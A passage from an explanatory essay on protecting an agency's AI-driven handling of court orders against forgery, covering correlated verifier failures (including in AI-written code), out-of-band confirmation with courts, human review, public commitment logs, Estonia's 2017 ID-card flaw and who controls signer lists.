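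Supporters of the technique criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The study's real limits are that it used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. However, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and got a similar result. They tested 48 of the resulting programs and counted 429 shared failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, even when they were written by different companies' models in different programming languages.

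Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average in a million tests, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern across 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if their failures had been independent, and less than 30% when one model wrote every program in the group. An agency therefore gains little by asking one model to write two verifiers.

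### Choosing the pair

Two products with different names may contain the same code. BoringSSL began as a copy of OpenSSL, and both accepted the false PayPal certificate. Before pairing two verifiers, the agency should list the libraries each one uses, including those for parsing and arithmetic. The verifiers should also keep separate copies of the list of keys, because a false entry in a shared list would cause errors in both.

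Separate code can still follow the same faulty or unclear rules. Many token libraries accepted "none" as an algorithm because the token format allowed it. Programmers may also interpret an unclear standard differently, which leads to false rejections. The narrow format helps because it leaves fewer rules to interpret.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest choosing each layer to be strong where the others are weak. The agency could pair a widely used library, which many people have tested, with a formally proved verifier, which has fewer users but stronger guarantees about its parser and rules.

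A forger also chooses what to send, whereas the inputs in these experiments were random. Once he knows of a file that both verifiers accept, his chance of success is close to 100%. The one-in-a-million figure can only be the agency's estimate of the chance that such a file exists and that a forger has found it.

Testing can't establish a figure that low in practice. Even with random forgeries, the agency would have to test about three million in a row without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about life-critical software, which must have extremely low failure rates, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Paired verifiers are worth having, but the agency shouldn't multiply their error rates and rely on the result.

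### Asking the court

No number of verifiers will catch an order signed with a stolen key. To catch one, the agency has to ask the court whether it issued the order. The tool can send the order's number and digest to the court's register, which confirms whether they match an entry. The digest is necessary because a forger could put the number of a genuine order on an order for a different file.

To confirm an order, the agency must use contact details it already holds, not those in the order. In *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024), the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send companies emergency data requests, which police use to ask for a user's details without first getting a warrant. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) found sellers offering to send such requests with forged court-approved documents, and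 others selling access to the hacked accounts. A company that replies to the sender's address to confirm a request may therefore be writing to the forger.

According to CyberInsider, the FBI advises companies to examine the signatures, logos and legal codes in a request. This catches careless forgeries, but anyone with a genuine document can copy all three. Asking the court is a better test because the forger doesn't control the answer.

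Confirmation must not depend on the same library either. If the register is online, the agency's software checks the register's certificate. The Windows and wolfSSL flaws let forgers imitate websites as well as signers, so a forger who could intercept the connection might answer the agency's query himself. The agency can use a different library for this connection, or telephone a number it has on file.

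Confirmation doesn't catch orders that a judge was deceived into signing, or orders from a corrupt clerk who can edit the register. The fraud reports show that forgers exploit weak confirmation, but they don't measure how many forgeries a separate channel would stop.

### Delays, human review and public logs

The agency can add a waiting period before any act it can't undo. For example, the AI system could notify the court as soon as it accepts a release order, then wait a day before sending the file. The notice matters as much as the wait, since the court can't object to an order it doesn't know about. The AI system should act at once on the order to seal a witness's file, and confirm the order afterwards.

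Some releases are urgent, but a forger can also mark an order urgent. An order marked urgent should therefore get a faster check, such as an immediate telephone call, but the check should never be skipped.

The agency gets 2,000 orders a year, or about eight each working day, which is few enough for a person to review every release. The reviewer should see the verified order and the court's reply, not the AI system's summary, because a summary can make a bad order look reasonable. Reviewers who see almost only genuine orders will probably become less careful. A daily limit on automatic releases would cap the loss from an unnoticed flaw.

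Public logs would help the court discover forgeries that passed the check. If the agency publishes an entry for every order it receives, the court can look for entries that match none of its own orders. If the court also publishes an entry for every order it issues, outsiders can see when the agency has ignored one.

Sealed cases make this harder. An entry can't contain the order, and even the order's digest might reveal too much, because someone could guess the wording and compute digests until one matched. The court can prevent this by recording a commitment, which is a digest of the order combined with a long random number. It can reveal the number later to prove what the entry stood for.

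*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of this kind for secret surveillance orders in the US federal courts. Judges, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments and prove that they had followed the rules without revealing the cases. The researchers' tests suggested that the system could handle the whole federal judiciary's workload. But it was a prototype, and MIT News reported at the time that the researchers were still exploring whether particular judges would try it. The work is therefore evidence that such logs are feasible, but it doesn't show how well they expose forgeries in use.

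### Between the announcement and the patch

When someone announces a flaw in the agency's verifier, forgers learn of it too. The agency then has to stop relying on the verifier quickly, without halting all its work.

The best-documented case of withdrawing trust on a large scale comes from Estonia. The flaw was in how the chips on its national identity cards generated keys, not in a verifier. In principle, someone could compute a card's private key from its public key and then sign as the card's owner. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), researchers reported the flaw on 30 August 2017, and it affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

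The authorities at first kept the cards in use. EDRi's *Estonian eID article* (2017) quotes an official statement of 5 September that the risk was "not enough to cancel the cards". They suspended 760,000 certificates on 3 November, 65 days after the report. In a statement on ID.ee (2017), the government said that it knew of no identity theft but that the threat had become real, and warned of disruption in hospitals.

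Replacing the keys was slow, and technical problems affected the updates from the start. Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight* reported that only 15,000 people had managed to update remotely the day before the suspension. A month later, more than half of the affected cards still had no new certificates.

Preparation limited the damage. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) notes that the ID cards already contained several cryptographic libraries, so many owners could switch to an unaffected method without getting a new card. Suspending the certificates instead of revoking them also made renewal easier. Cybernetica, which worked on the repair, adds in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* that time stamps kept earlier signatures usable.

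An agency with a flawed verifier has an easier task, since it can withdraw its trust in one place and the courts can keep their keys. The AI system should then do the following:

1. Stop releasing files on the strength of that verifier, unless staff have established that the flaw doesn't affect the agency's version and settings.
2. Continue to accept incoming orders, store the original files, and tell the court that there is a delay.
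3. Carry out urgent orders only after another, unaffected verifier has accepted them and the court has confirmed them.
4. Continue to act at once on orders that protect someone and that the agency can reverse, such as sealing a file, and confirm them later.
5. After staff have installed the patch, check the stored orders again, along with every order accepted since the agency began using the flawed version.

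The NSA recommended some similar measures for the 2020 Windows flaw. It advised administrators who could not patch every computer at once to start with those that many others relied on or that were directly exposed to the internet. It also noted that inspection devices with non-Windows verifiers could protect unpatched computers behind them, and advised administrators to search the devices' logs for attempted attacks. The advisory gives no results from organisations that followed this advice.

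This agency can manage the workload. If the patch takes 10 working days to install, about 80 orders arrive in the meantime. Confirming each by telephone might take 10 minutes, or about 13 hours in total. A company that receives thousands of orders a day would have to arrange an automatic alternative in advance.

Notices about flaws can also be false. Stopping releases because of a false notice loses the agency time, but restarting them because of one gives a forger the files. The AI system should therefore be able to stop releases by itself, but only named staff should be able to restart them. Staff must obtain the patch by a route that doesn't rely on the flawed verifier, then confirm that the new version rejects a known forgery.

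### Who can block or admit an order

These measures give new power to the people who run them. Whoever maintains the list of signers can block a court's orders by removing its key, or get false orders accepted by adding a key. The people who run the confirmation channel can also block a lawful order by not replying.

Private companies may end up with some of this power. KrebsOnSecurity's *Fighting Fake EDRs With ‘Credit Ratings’ for Police* describes how Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent, founded a start-up to screen police data requests for technology companies, in part by rating how trustworthy each police authority is. The service could stop many fake requests, but a poor rating could delay a genuine emergency request from a small police force the start-up knows little about.

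Estonian authorities had to decide who could renew first, and for the weekend after the suspension they reserved updates for about 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors and justice officials. The choice was reasonable, but it determined who could sign documents electronically that weekend.

The agency in the example has a conflict of interest, because the court's orders are directed at it. If it alone controls the list, it can remove an office whose orders it dislikes and describe the result as a technical failure. It is safer to require one person from the agency and one from the judiciary to approve each change, and to record every change where both institutions can see it. The confirmation service should also have a deadline for replies, after which a named official on each side has to deal with the order.

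Both institutions also need a way to deliver an order when the electronic system is down or under dispute, such as a paper order that a court officer brings in person. Such a fallback is easy to lose once everything is automated. By the time of Estonia's suspension, close to 5,000 public and private services used the card, and the Estonian Information System Authority no longer considered handwritten signatures and in-person identity checks an acceptable alternative for most of them. Schneier on Security's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) quotes a recommendation that the country rely less on a single identity platform and encourage the use of several. To maintain its own fallback, the agency needs enough trained staff to handle orders without the AI system, and they need to practise from time to time.
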